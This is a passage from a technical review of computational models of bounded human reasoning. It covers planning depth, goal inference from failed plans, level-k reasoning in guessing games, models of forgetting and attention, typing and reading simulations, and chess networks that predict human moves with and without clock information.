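Beginners look ahead much less. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, invented or adapted 121 board games and asked 238 people to judge who would win each one before playing any of them. A model that simulates about six plays of a game, with players who look one move ahead, explained 81% of the variation between games in people's average judgements. This is about as much as any model could explain, given how much the participants disagreed. A version that searches about five moves deep, which makes it better at the games, and scores positions in a more expert way explained only 65%. One with random players explained 47%.

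### Goals from plans that fail

A helper also needs to know what the person in front of it is trying to do now, which it can't learn just by estimating a budget from many past choices. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem in mazes with locked doors, where each key opens one door and the goal is one of three gems. If someone uses their only key on the first door on the way to the blue gem and then gets stuck at a second, an onlooker can still tell that they wanted the blue gem. Methods that assume the goal always stays within reach cannot infer this.

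The simulated person plans a little, acts, and plans again. Each search runs until a randomly drawn budget is used up. The person then heads for the most promising place found so far and starts a new search on arrival, or sooner if something unexpected happens. With the settings in most of the tests, the average budget works out at 38 states. During the search, the chance of examining state $s$ next is proportional to

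$$e^{-f(s)/\gamma},$$

where $f(s)$ is the cost of getting there plus a rough estimate of the distance left to the goal, and $\gamma$ sets how erratic the search is. This is the exponential formula of the Boltzmann model applied to steps of thought. The person may plan badly, but then carries out the plan without further slips.

The observer program starts with a set of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. After every action, it gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the action, drops those that did not, and extends any plan that has run out. It avoids solving the whole maze for every possible goal, the step that makes inference with a Boltzmann model so slow.

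Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people to watch ten routes, six of them inefficient or failed, and judge the goal as each one unfolded. The program's judgements had a correlation of 0.89 with the human averages, against 0.51 for the Boltzmann version. In one route, the person picks up a key that suggests the goal is the yellow gem, then walks back for a second key, which makes sense only if the goal is the blue gem. When the person turned round, the participants' judgements changed, and so did the program's. The Boltzmann version still favoured the yellow gem, because it treats undoing an earlier move as a fairly likely slip.

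The pilot had only eight people, and the program could agree with human onlookers and still be wrong. The program was also tested on 150 routes in each of two puzzles, walked or built by five other people. Once three quarters of the route was complete, it identified the correct goal 79% of the time in one puzzle and 73% in the other, compared with 33% and 20% for guessing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did not report the Boltzmann version's accuracy on those routes. On simulated routes in the door puzzle, a Boltzmann version that was given each route in advance scored 80% at the same point, against 74% for the program, so the program's advantage lies more in speed and in interpreting failed plans than in overall accuracy.

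### Depth that changes with the situation

One person may also plan further ahead in some problems than in others. Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, designed puzzles in which players trace a path through a grid to collect gems without crossing the same point twice. Going to the nearest gem each time solves some puzzles but leads to a dead end in others, where the player has to plan for as many as eight gems at once. People adjusted how far ahead they planned to what each puzzle required.

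Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, estimate this changing depth together with the reward. They train several simulated planners that share one reward. Each planner counts the reward explicitly over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate for later steps. A separate network learns how much weight to give each planner in each situation. They used recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated motorway. The table shows how often each method's most likely action matched the person's action in episodes held out of training.

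| Method | Crossing | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward learning, no limit on foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One limited depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Mixture of depths, fixed for the episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mixture of depths that changes with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Imitation, with no reward or planning | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Limiting a model's foresight improves its predictions, and varying the limit with the situation improves them further. Plain imitation still predicts best, although on the motorway a simple rule based on time to collision did equally well.

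Whether the method improves the inference of goals is less clear. The rewards it learned had a correlation of 0.75 with those from standard reward learning in the crossing task and 0.86 in the motorway task. Rewards from two runs of the same method correlate only slightly better, at 0.80 to 0.88. Allowing for limited foresight therefore changed the inferred goals rather little, although it changed the predicted actions a good deal. Kim and colleagues also looked for links between inferred depth and personality questionnaires, and found only weak ones, with anxiety and impulsivity. The motorway estimates of how depth changes near another car varied a lot between training runs.

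A budget is easier to estimate if the modeller can choose the task. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) ranks tasks by how much uncertainty about a person's limits each is expected to remove. Suppose a person prefers the far exit and has a 60% chance of a budget of 3 and a 40% chance of a budget of 8. The open maze removes no uncertainty, because both budgets lead to the same exit, while the tangled maze removes all 0.97 bits. Dubey and colleagues tested the method on simulated planners exploring small trees of hidden rewards, and found that no single tree was best for every purpose.

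### Reasoning about other people's reasoning

Reasoning about other people adds another kind of depth, because what I should do may depend on what you expect me to do. The standard test is the guessing game, which Nagel (1995) studied in an early experiment in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins.

A level-0 player doesn't think about the other players and might pick any number, with an average of 50. A level-1 player expects that average and picks 33.3. A level-2 player expects everyone to pick 33.3 and picks 22.2, and a level-3 player picks 14.8. Each further level multiplies the answer by two thirds. If all the players continued this reasoning forever, they would all pick 0, the only number that is two thirds of itself. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, the outcome in which no player can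 do better by changing only their own choice.

Level-$k$ models assume that each player expects everybody else to stop exactly one step sooner. Cognitive hierarchy models assume that players expect a mixture of all the lower levels. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) covers both with one formula. If $f(h)$ is the share of players at level $h$, a player at level $k$ picks

$$s_k = \frac{2}{3} \cdot \frac{\sum_{h=0}^{k-1} p^{\,k-h} f(h)\, s_h}{\sum_{h=0}^{k-1} p^{\,k-h} f(h)},$$

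where $p$ sets how much attention the player pays to levels further down. As $p$ approaches 0, only the next level down counts, which gives the level-$k$ model. At $p = 1$, each lower level counts in proportion to its actual share, which gives the cognitive hierarchy.

Researchers usually take the shares from a Poisson distribution with an average of $\tau$ steps. With $\tau = 1.5$, a typical estimate from experiments, 22% of players are at level 0 and 33% at level 1. A level-2 player in the hierarchy assumes everyone else is in these two groups, in the ratio 40 to 60. This player therefore expects an average of $0.4 \times 50 + 0.6 \times 33.3 = 40$ and picks 26.7.

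| Level | Share of players | Pick, level-$k$ | Pick, cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

If people play according to the hierarchy, the average is 33.5 and the winning number is 22.3. An AI adviser that assumed everyone reasons perfectly would recommend 0, which would lose. In the maze, more search never leads to a worse exit, but in this game a player can think too far ahead of the others.

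Each level follows from the ones below it, so this kind of reasoning is also an anytime procedure, and a modeller can treat the level as an inference budget. But a low level doesn't necessarily reflect limited reasoning ability, since a player who could reason for ten steps may stop at two because they expect the others to stop at one. The number a player picks can also be a poor guide to their level. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) classifies players by the reasons they give to their team-mates. In one example, a player expects some people to pick 90 and others to respond with 60, so they suggest a number between 40 and 60. This is level-2 reasoning, but anyone who saw only the number would take it for level 0.

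In *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) tested these ideas on a much larger scale. They collected 93,460 choices from 4,900 people in 2,416 games, in which two players each choose between two options and receive a payoff that depends on both players' choices. They scored each model from 0% for random guessing to 100% for the accuracy of a neural network trained on the same choices.

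| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 24% |
| Level 1, with random error and dislike of risk | 82% |
| Level 2, with an amount of error that depends on the game | 96% |
| Level and amount of error both depend on the game | 97% |

Most of the gain over equilibrium comes from modelling a player who thinks one step ahead and makes mistakes. The next largest gain comes from letting the amount of error vary between games. People made more errors in games that were harder to work out, such as those with awkward trade-offs between the options. They also took longer over these games and felt less sure of their answers.

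Letting the level vary as well added only one point. This challenges the idea that people differ from one task to the next mainly in how many steps they take, because here they seem to differ in how reliably they carry out each step. However, games with two options per player are a weak test of depth because many levels of reasoning lead to the same choice, whereas in the guessing game each level leads to a different answer.

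## Limits of memory, attention and representation

People who reason correctly can still choose badly if their beliefs about the situation are faulty. Suppose a sign at the entrance to the maze shows which of two corridors leads to the far exit, worth 10. The other corridor is a dead end, worth nothing, and the near exit is worth 6 as before. Someone who remembers the sign should take the corridor it shows. Someone who has forgotten it would have to guess between the corridors, which is worth $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0 = 5$ on average, so the near exit is the better choice given what they believe.

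A person's picture of a maze can be wrong because they forgot something, did not look, or simplified. They may have read a sign and forgotten it, or walked past without reading it. They may also have seen the whole maze but planned with a simpler version that left out an important wall. A reminder is enough for someone who forgot the sign, but it would not make sense to someone who never read it. Someone who simplified the maze needs to hear about the wall.

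To model such people in computational rationality, write $\theta$ for their limits and $\tilde b_t$ for the belief that the limits leave them with at time $t$. The model predicts the policy that earns the most reward among those that depend only on this belief:

$$\pi_\theta = \operatorname{argmax}_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r(s_t, a_t)\right], \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde b_t).$$

The modeller usually finds this policy by reinforcement learning, in which a simulated person practises the task many thousands of times. Unlike in ACT-R, the modeller does not have to write rules of behaviour, but must still specify the task, the reward and the exact form of each limit.

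### The best action on a corrupted memory

Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, proposed a general model of this kind for memory. At each moment the simulated person goes through three steps:

1. They add the latest observation $o_t$ and their last action to the history they remember, and a forgetting process then corrupts it: $\tilde h_t \sim f_\theta(\tilde h_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1})$.
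2. They use Bayes' rule to work out how likely each state of the world is, treating the corrupted history as if it were true: $\tilde b_t(s) = P(s_t = s \mid \tilde h_t)$.
3. They choose an action by the Boltzmann formula, $P(a) \propto e^{\beta Q_\theta(\tilde b_t, a)}$, where $Q_\theta$ is the total reward they can expect after taking action $a$ with that belief.

In this model, the person's belief has to be recomputed at every step from everything they still remember, because if they forget something from step 3 at step 20, that may change how they interpret everything else. A person with perfect memory could instead update their belief one observation at a time.

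Suppose the person in the maze with the sign has a 10% chance of forgetting the sign at each step, and needs 2 steps to reach the corridors in the open layout and 8 in the tangled one. The probability that they still remember the sign when they reach the corridors is $0.9^2 = 0.81$ in the open maze and $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$ in the tangled one. If the person always makes the best choice for their belief and never goes back to the sign, these are also their chances of taking the far exit. Forgetting is therefore another possible explanation of the original pair of choices. If forgetting is the cause, more time to think would not help the person, but another look at the sign would.

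Zhu and colleagues tested the model in a T-maze, a classic test of working memory. The simulated person starts in a hallway and sees only the three-by-three block of squares around them. A room at the bottom contains an object, such as a ball, and the reward is at the end of the arm of the T that has the same object. The reward shrinks with every step, and the wrong arm earns nothing. The forgetting rate $\theta$ is the chance that the person forgets any one remembered sighting of the object at each step.

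| Forgetting rate | What the simulated person does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Takes one step down to see the object, then goes straight to the matching arm |
| 0.4 | Stays to collect several sightings of the object before leaving |
| 0.7 | Leaves, forgets the object before the turn, and goes back to check |
| 1 | Ignores the room and guesses |

At a forgetting rate of 0.4, it makes sense for the person to stay and keep looking because each sighting is a separate memory. One sighting has only a 22% chance of surviving three rounds of forgetting, but if the person looks on four steps in a row, the chance that at least one sighting survives three rounds after the last look is 40%. At a rate of 1, visiting the room would take time and leave the person knowing no more than before, so skipping the visit makes sense even though it seems careless.

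Each forgetting rate has its own trained policy, so every simulated person has fully adapted to their own forgetfulness. Real people may not know how much they forget, especially if their memory has recently got worse. Someone who overrates their memory would leave the room too early, and the model would then underestimate their forgetting rate or fail to fit their behaviour at all.

### Estimating how much a person forgets

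An assistant sees only the person's moves, so it has to estimate their forgetting rate and what they currently remember together. An exact calculation would cover every possible sequence of lost memories, which soon become too numerous to handle. Zhu and colleagues approximate it with nested particle filtering, which uses a limited set of guesses.

The method keeps several candidate forgetting rates and, for each rate, several versions of what the person might now remember. As the person moves, the memories in each version fade at that version's rate. Versions that predict the person's moves well gain weight, as the guesses about goals did in the mazes with locked doors. A rate gains weight when its versions predict well on average. For example, if the person turns back towards the room, versions in which they still remember the ball lose weight. Low forgetting rates then lose weight too,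 because most of their versions still include the ball.

The average error in the estimated rate fell by 90% within 45 steps and by 95% within 78. Most of the improvement came in the first 20 to 30 steps, or two to three runs through the maze. For a simulated person with a true rate of 0.4, the program took some time to distinguish 0.4 from 0.6, because both rates can lead to the same moves.

The maze with the sign shows how hard this ambiguity can be to resolve. With a forgetting rate of 0.1, the probability that a person takes the far exit in the open layout and the near exit in the tangled one is $0.81 \times 0.57 = 0.46$, and with a rate of 0.3 it is $0.49 \times 0.94 = 0.46$. These two choices therefore do not help distinguish the rates, although a person with the higher rate needs help far more often.

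Zhu and colleagues then trained an assistant to use these estimates. At each step it can do nothing, remind the person of something they saw earlier for a small penalty, or tell them which way to go for a larger one. It earns a reward when the person reaches the goal. The assistant learned to intervene rarely with people whose rates were 0.3 or lower. It gave many more reminders, and some direct advice, to those with rates between 0.4 and 0.8, usually just before the turn. At 0.9 and above, it relied more on telling people which way to go, since they would probably forget a reminder immediately.

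All the users in these tests were simulated. The program already had the rules of the maze and the exact form of the forgetting process, so it had to infer only the forgetting rate and the memories that followed from it. The assistant knew where the goal was, and its users always believed reminders and took advice whenever they were uncertain enough. The results show that a program can infer a user's forgetting rate from their moves if the rest of its model is correct. A real person might resent a reminder, or might go back to the room out of caution rather than forgetfulness.

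### Planning with fewer walls

People can also lose details on purpose. Nobody planning a drive across a city thinks about every street, and a map with every street on it would be harder to plan with. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, proposed that people choose which details to include by weighing their usefulness against the effort of keeping them in mind. They call the chosen set of details, $c$, a construal. Its value is

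$$\text{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|,$$

where VOR stands for value of representation, $\pi_c$ is the best plan for the simplified task, $U(\pi_c)$ is how well that plan works in the real one, and $|c|$ is the number of details included.

Suppose wall A blocks the obvious route to the far exit, and wall B is beside it but not in the way. A person who forgets about wall A walks into it and loses 3 points finding a way round.

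| Walls included in the plan | Payoff in the real maze | Cost of the details | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| A | 10 | 1 | **9** |
| B | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Both | 10 | 2 | 8 |

The best plan accounts for wall A and ignores wall B. If the penalty for walking into wall A were only half a point, the best plan would ignore both walls. The person would then sometimes bump into a wall in plain view, which an onlooker could easily mistake for clumsiness.

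To test the theory, Ho and colleagues showed people small mazes, each with seven obstacles that changed from one maze to the next. In the first experiment, 161 people moved a dot to the goal in twelve mazes and, after each one, rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. They reported more awareness of the obstacles that the model included. So did 162 other people who could not see the obstacles once they started to move, and so had to plan the whole route in advance.

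People's ratings of their own awareness are weak evidence, so a further experiment tested memory directly. It used mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best route but still affected which route was best. After finishing a maze, people saw two obstacles and had to say which one had been in it. As the model predicted, they remembered obstacles that mattered to the plan better than those that did not, and distance from the route did not explain the difference.

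Ho and colleagues used two control groups to test whether people simply remember whatever catches the eye or whatever they pass on the way. They showed 88 new people the same patterns for the same length of time, but gave them an unrelated task. Another 80 followed a trail of markers along somebody else's route, without having to plan. After accounting for what these two groups remembered, the model still helped to predict what the planners remembered. It also predicted which obstacles people uncovered with the mouse when all of them started out hidden. Ten rival measures, including distance to the goal and the squares that standard search algorithms visit, could not replace the model.

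### Remembering what the imagined route touched

The theory has the same regress as the value of computation, because a person could find out that wall B is harmless only by planning with it in mind. Ho and colleagues offered their model as a standard for what people ought to include, and did not explain how people work this out.

*"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) fills the gap with a simple procedure. The simulated person begins with almost nothing in mind except the goal and their own position. They imagine moving along a promising route and look at the real scene just ahead of the imagined position. They add an obstacle to their mental picture only when the route runs into it, then replan from there. They gradually forget obstacles that have not come up for a while. The procedure never has to compare different sets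 of details.

The two accounts usually agree, but they differ when a wall blocks one of two equally promising routes. The value-guided model always includes the wall in a person's mental representation, whereas under the just-in-time model, a person who happens to imagine the other route first never notices the wall.

Chen and colleagues reanalysed the earlier maze experiments and added two of their own, in which people predicted where a ball would land after falling through a set of obstacles. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and what people remembered or uncovered.

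| Task | Just-in-time | Value-guided |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes, memory for obstacles | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Mazes, obstacles uncovered, first experiment | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Mazes, obstacles uncovered, second experiment | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Falling ball, memory for obstacles | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Falling ball, obstacles chosen to separate the models | 0.84 | −0.65 |

The last row is the most informative. The ball was certain to hit some of these obstacles, but they made no difference to where it landed. It had only an even chance of hitting others, but those could change where it landed a great deal. People remembered the obstacles that made no difference better, which is the opposite of what the value-guided model predicts. The just-in-time model correctly predicted this with settings the researchers had fixed in the previous experiment.

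This counts against the claim that people strike the best balance between detail and usefulness. They seem to remember what they encountered in their imagination, which is often but not always what matters. However, the clearest evidence comes from predicting a ball's motion, and planning a route may differ. The scenes were also still pictures with a few relevant objects, whereas a busy street is moving and more crowded.

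The positions of obstacles on the screen also affect how people represent a maze. Da Silva Castanheira, Shea and Fleming (2025), in *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, reanalysed two of the maze experiments and ran a new one with an eye tracker. People who were aware of an obstacle tended to be aware of its nearest neighbours, even when those neighbours had no bearing on the route. Their representation of the maze was closer to the value-guided ideal when the relevant obstacles were all on the left or all on the right. The effect varied a lot from person to person. The results suggest that an assistant could help someone plan by rearranging a display, without giving advice.

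### Drivers who do not look

A driver who has never seen an icy winter may pay no attention to ice. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, added such habits to the value-guided model. The probability that a driver plans with the set of objects $C$ in situation $s$ becomes

$$P(C \mid s) \propto e^{\text{VOR}(s, C) + H_\lambda(s, C)},$$

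where $H_\lambda$ adds a bonus or penalty for each kind of object. A penalty of 10 for ice, for example, means that the driver leaves an ice patch out of the plan unless ignoring it would be costly enough. In one simulated street, a driver with this penalty drove over a harmless patch but avoided another close to parked cars. A driver with a penalty of 100 drove over both.

Banerjee and colleagues tested whether a standard reward-learning method could describe the same behaviour by assuming that the driver likes ice. They gave the method 100 drives by a simulated driver who tended to overlook ice, and let it fit an extra reward for driving over ice between traffic cones, along with two kinds of random error and a preference for early rewards. The driver had used two icy gaps between the cones about equally often, but the fitted model used mostly one of them, moved more erratically, and sometimes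 never reached its destination. When drivers don't see the ice, they plan as if the road were dry, and no reward that the method could fit produced the same plan in this street.

Some habits are easier to infer than others. With 125 drives from each of 1,000 simulated drivers, the method recovered the settings for ice and cones well, but did worse for parked cars. Hitting a parked car is so serious that even a driver inclined to overlook parked cars will usually attend to them, which hides the inclination. The researchers also tested the method on ten traffic scenes from recordings of real roads, where about 12 minutes of driving was enough to recover a driver's settings. The other cars followed their recorded paths, but the driver whose attention the method inferred was again simulated. Each driver chose what to attend to at the start and never changed, which is unrealistic when a child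 may step into the road.

Drivers also look away from the road to read a message or change the music. *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025) describes Jokinen and colleagues' computational rationality model of this behaviour. While looking at a screen, the driver relies on a belief about where the car is, and that belief becomes less certain the longer the glance lasts. Looking back at the road restores certainty but interrupts the other task. At 100 kilometres an hour a car covers 28 metres every second, so the same glance carries more risk than it would in slow traffic. The model predicts how drivers adjust their glances to their speed, to the difficulty of the other task and to a system that keeps the car in its lane. It represents the road too simply to apply to many other situations.

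A glance that is optimal in this sense may still be dangerous. The model computes the best behaviour given the driver's own rewards and beliefs, so a driver who cares too much about a message will look at it for too long.

### Typing and reading

Researchers have tested models of typing and reading more directly against people. *Simulating Errors in Touchscreen Typing* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents Typoist, a simulated typist with limits on its fingers, memory and eyesight. Its fingers land less accurately when they move faster. The chance that it forgets to type the next letter is $1 - e^{-kt}$, where $t$ is the time since it last checked the text. If $k$ is 0.01 per second, the chance is about 5% after five seconds and about 10% after ten. It can also overlook a mistake while checking, but this is less likely if it looks for longer. Within these limits, the typist learns where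 to look and what to press to best balance speed and accuracy.

The researchers adjusted the limits to suit each group and compared the model's results with the human ones. The table gives typing speed in words per minute and the percentages of extra, missing and wrong letters, with the human figure first and the model's second. The first three groups could not correct their errors. The last group could, but without automatic correction.

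| Group | Speed | Extra | Missing | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young adults | 29.4 / 29.6 | 0.25 / 0.36 | 0.17 / 0.16 | 3.5 / 2.5 |
| People with Parkinson's disease | 19.8 / 16.2 | 6.6 / 2.8 | 1.1 / 2.2 | 12.4 / 12.9 |
| Elderly people | 4.7 / 5.6 | 4.6 / 0.5 | 10.8 / 10.1 | 5.8 / 4.8 |
| Online volunteers | 35.7 / 38.0 | 0.97 / 0.02 | 0.94 / 0.06 | 1.8 / 6.4 |

The model reproduces the main differences between the first three groups. Elderly people mostly leave letters out, which fits a limit on memory, while people with Parkinson's disease mostly hit the wrong key, which fits a limit on the fingers. But these groups had only 8 to 15 members, and some agreement was expected because the researchers tuned the limits to each group. The model's mismatches with human typing are therefore more informative. It produces about a tenth of the extra letters that elderly people type. For the online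 volunteers, nearly all the errors it leaves in the text are wrong letters, while people leave a mixture. A keyboard designer who relied on the model would put too much effort into preventing wrong letters.

Reading involves the same trade-off between continuing and checking. *Hierarchical Resource Rationality Explains Human Reading Behavior* (Bai, Jin and colleagues, 2026) simulates a reader who decides at three levels: which letters of a word to look at, which word to read next, and which sentence to read or reread. The reader sees clearly only near where they are looking, and can hold only some of the text's ideas in short-term memory. Each eye movement takes time and effort, and the reward depends on how well the reader understands the text.

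The researchers tested it on new data from 39 people who read short texts with a time limit of 30, 60 or 90 seconds.

| What people did | 30 seconds | 90 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Reading speed, words per minute | 192 | 166 |
| Words skipped | 39% | 31% |
| Rate of looking back | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Multiple-choice questions right | 59% | 83% |
| Score for free recall | 0.44 | 0.52 |

The simulated reader changed in the same directions. This tests the model under changed conditions, but the researchers had extended it for this test, adding the remaining time to what the reader knows and adjusting the reward for time pressure. In ordinary reading, the model's gaze lengthened on longer words by almost exactly as much as people's does, but it shortened on predictable words by nearly three times as much. The model therefore seems to rely too heavily on guessing what comes next.

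Bai and colleagues also removed the limits one at a time to see which the model needed. With unlimited memory, the simulated reader read faster than people, looked back less and scored far higher on both tests of understanding. When it gave too little weight to later rewards, it kept returning to the first few words or never got beyond the opening sentences. An assistant that assumed perfect memory would therefore greatly overestimate how much of a page people take in, and could not explain why they look back.

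## Models of limited humans learned from records of behaviour

To build a simulated reader or typist, researchers have to decide in advance which limits the person has. They can avoid this by training a neural network on records of what people did, so that it predicts their behaviour. The records include people's mistakes, so the network learns those too. This kind of model is called a black-box model because it is fitted to behaviour without assumptions about goals or thought processes.

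Let $x_n$ be everything the network sees about the $n$-th decision and $a_n$ what the person did. The network gives each action a probability $p_\phi(a \mid x)$, and training adjusts its internal settings $\phi$ to minimise the negative log-likelihood,

$$L(\phi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p_\phi(a_n \mid x_n).$$

A network that gave every actual choice a probability of 1 would score 0, and one that always gave each of two options a probability of 0.5 would score $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

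Given enough records of people walking through mazes, a network that takes the wall layout as input would learn that people choose the far exit in open layouts and the near exit in tangled ones, without anyone having to count steps of search. But if the records contain no mazes with a marked route, the network has no direct evidence of what people do when a helper marks one.

The network also can't learn the effect of anything missing from $x$. Suppose that in the tangled maze, 60% of people with plenty of time take the far exit but only 10% of people in a hurry do, and that the two groups are the same size. If $x$ doesn't include whether a person is in a hurry, the network will predict 35% for everybody, which is wrong for both groups. The same problem occurs in chess when the network's input leaves out the clock.

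### From weakened engines to Maia-3

Programmers first tried to imitate human chess players by weakening strong programs. The weakened programs play worse, but their mistakes are not the ones people make. In 2020 Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues instead released the Maia networks described earlier, one for each of nine rating bands from 1100 to 1900. Maia-2 replaced them in 2024 with a single network that takes the players' ratings as an input. Allie, published in 2025, treats a game as text and predicts the next move much as a language model predicts the next word.

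*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced the current version, Maia-3. The model takes as input the current position, the seven previous positions and both players' ratings. It represents each rating as a blend of two learned lists of numbers, one for a rating of 0 and the other for 5000, so a rating of 1500 is 70% the first and 30% the second. This lets the network apply what it learns at one rating to neighbouring ratings.

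The researchers trained the network on blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes, played on the website Lichess between January 2023 and July 2025. Most Lichess players are of middling strength, so the researchers resampled the games to represent all levels equally. They tested the network on 884,049 positions from 2022, leaving out the opening moves because a network can easily memorise them. The table shows how often each model's top prediction matched the move the person played.

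| Model | Parameters | Sees earlier moves | Searches ahead | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, nearest rating band | 92 million | No | No | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | No | No | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 175 billion | Yes | No | 53.7% |
| Allie | 355 million | Yes | No | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 355 million | Yes | Yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 79 million | Yes | No | 57.1% |

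Part of the progress comes from giving the network more of the game's history. A small version of Maia-3 predicted 54.0% of moves from the current position alone and 55.4% with the seven previous positions, and the difference was largest for weak players. Earlier moves reveal what the player was planning, even though the current position in principle contains everything needed to choose a move. Adding search to Allie raised its prediction accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Other researchers have fitted search budgets to chess players, but no part of these networks represents how far a person looks ahead.

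Accuracy cannot approach 100%, because people in the same position play different moves. If half of them play one move and half another, no model can predict more than half of their moves. Monroe and colleagues think their network is already near this ceiling for weak and average players, at around 50%. It improved most on very strong players, by up to 5 percentage points over the best earlier network without search.

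These figures describe the average player at a given rating. Monroe and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers identified individual players from a few of their games, and predicted a player's moves better after training a model further on that player's own games.

### What the clock adds

The Maia networks never learn how people play when nearly out of time, because their training data leave out every position after a player first has less than 30 seconds left. These positions were excluded because rushed moves are harder to predict. Allie's training data include them, and Allie also predicts how long a player will think, but its input includes only the time allowed for the whole game, not the time remaining. Players who tried Allie online complained that it took too long to move when only one move was reasonable.

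Two studies from 2026 gave the network information about the clock. In *Otter*, Kumar S (2026) trained a network of 15 million parameters on 117 million rapid games, which last roughly 8 to 25 minutes. Its inputs are the position, the ratings, the last 20 moves, the type of time limit and the share of the clock remaining. On 1.1 million positions from later games, a version without the previous moves or the time information predicted 47.6% of moves correctly. Adding the previous moves raised this to 52.9%, and adding the time information as well raised it to 55.2%.

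The 2.4-point gain from time information was similar for players of all strengths, ranging from 2.1 points for the weakest to 2.5 for those rated in the 1600s. Kumar S did not report the gain by time remaining, so it is unclear whether it comes from players in a rush. Without move or clock information, the network scored well below the 53.3% published for Maia-2, though on different positions, and a weak model has more to gain from any extra information.

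Dziwniel and Lu (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*. They trained two copies of a network with Maia-3's design on the same games, including very fast ones, but gave only one copy timing information: the time limit, both players' remaining time and how long the last eight moves took. That copy correctly predicted 56.2% of moves in about 1.5 million new positions, compared with 55.5% for the other. The table shows the results by the share of the starting time that the player had left, along with the average thinking time in seconds.

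| Time left | Moves predicted with the clock | Gain over no clock | Thinking time, people | Predicted with the clock | Predicted without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | 54.8% | 0.58 points | 4.5 | 4.3 | 5.2 |
| 20–50% | 59.4% | 0.81 points | 4.5 | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| 5–20% | 59.6% | 1.15 points | 2.4 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| Under 5% | 59.1% | 2.45 points | 1.2 | 1.3 | 3.1 |

The gain is therefore largest under time pressure, about four times as large in the last 5% of the clock as in the first half. The overall gain is small partly because only 3% of the positions fall in that last 5%. The gain is also larger for stronger players, perhaps because they manage their time more systematically and so respond to the clock more predictably.

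The clock made more difference to the quality of the moves. Dziwniel and Lu measured how much worse each move was than a strong program's choice, in hundredths of a pawn. People lost 60 on average with plenty of time and 136 with almost none. The network without the clock made moves that were 15 hundredths better than people's when almost no time was left, and it played worse than people did when there was plenty. It had learned an average of relaxed and hurried play, like the 35% in the maze. The network with the clock was close to the human figure at every stage.

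In the positions where players had under 5% of their time left, they blundered on 11.6% of moves. The network with the clock as an input blundered on 11.4%, and the network without it on 9.5%. When the researchers kept the same boards but changed the clock input to show plenty of time, the first network's rate fell to 9.0%. This shows that the network responds to the clock itself, not only to the kinds of position that arise late in a game. But nobody had the players replay these positions with more time, so the result doesn't show that they would have blundered less. In the four-in-a-row experiment described earlier, extra time did not improve people's play, so an assistant should not rely on such a prediction without testing it.

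Dziwniel and Lu also trained a larger network and compared it with the released Maia-3 on the same new positions. Their network was 0.4 points better on the kind of position Maia-3 was built for, 1.3 points better on all positions, and 4.9 points better in the last 5% of the clock. The two networks learned from different data, but most of the 4.9-point lead comes from the clock. When the researchers swapped the clock readings with those from random other positions, 4.3 points of that lead disappeared.

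A network can also predict most moves correctly and still make too few mistakes. Suppose that in some position 60% of players find the good move and the rest split equally among four blunders. A program that always plays the most likely move matches people 60% of the time and never blunders. One that draws its move at random from the same probabilities blunders 40% of the time, as people do, but matches them only 40% of the time ($0.6^2 + 4 \times 0.1^2$). Kumar S reports that Otter predicts too few blunders, and regards this as inherent in learning from human games. The results from Dziwniel and Lu suggest otherwise, since their network learned in the same way and matched the human rate once they drew its moves at random from its predicted probabilities. Random draws are therefore better for a realistic sparring partner, while taking the most likely move is better for guessing what a person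 will play next.

*UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) steers a chess network with written descriptions of the players and the game. In one version, these descriptions can include the time remaining.

### A language model trained on 160 experiments

Chess is unusual in having billions of recorded human decisions. Most tasks that psychologists study have far fewer, but there are many such tasks, and *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) pools the records of 160 experiments. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, covers more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. It describes each participant's whole session in text, including the instructions, what the participant saw, which key they pressed and what happened next.

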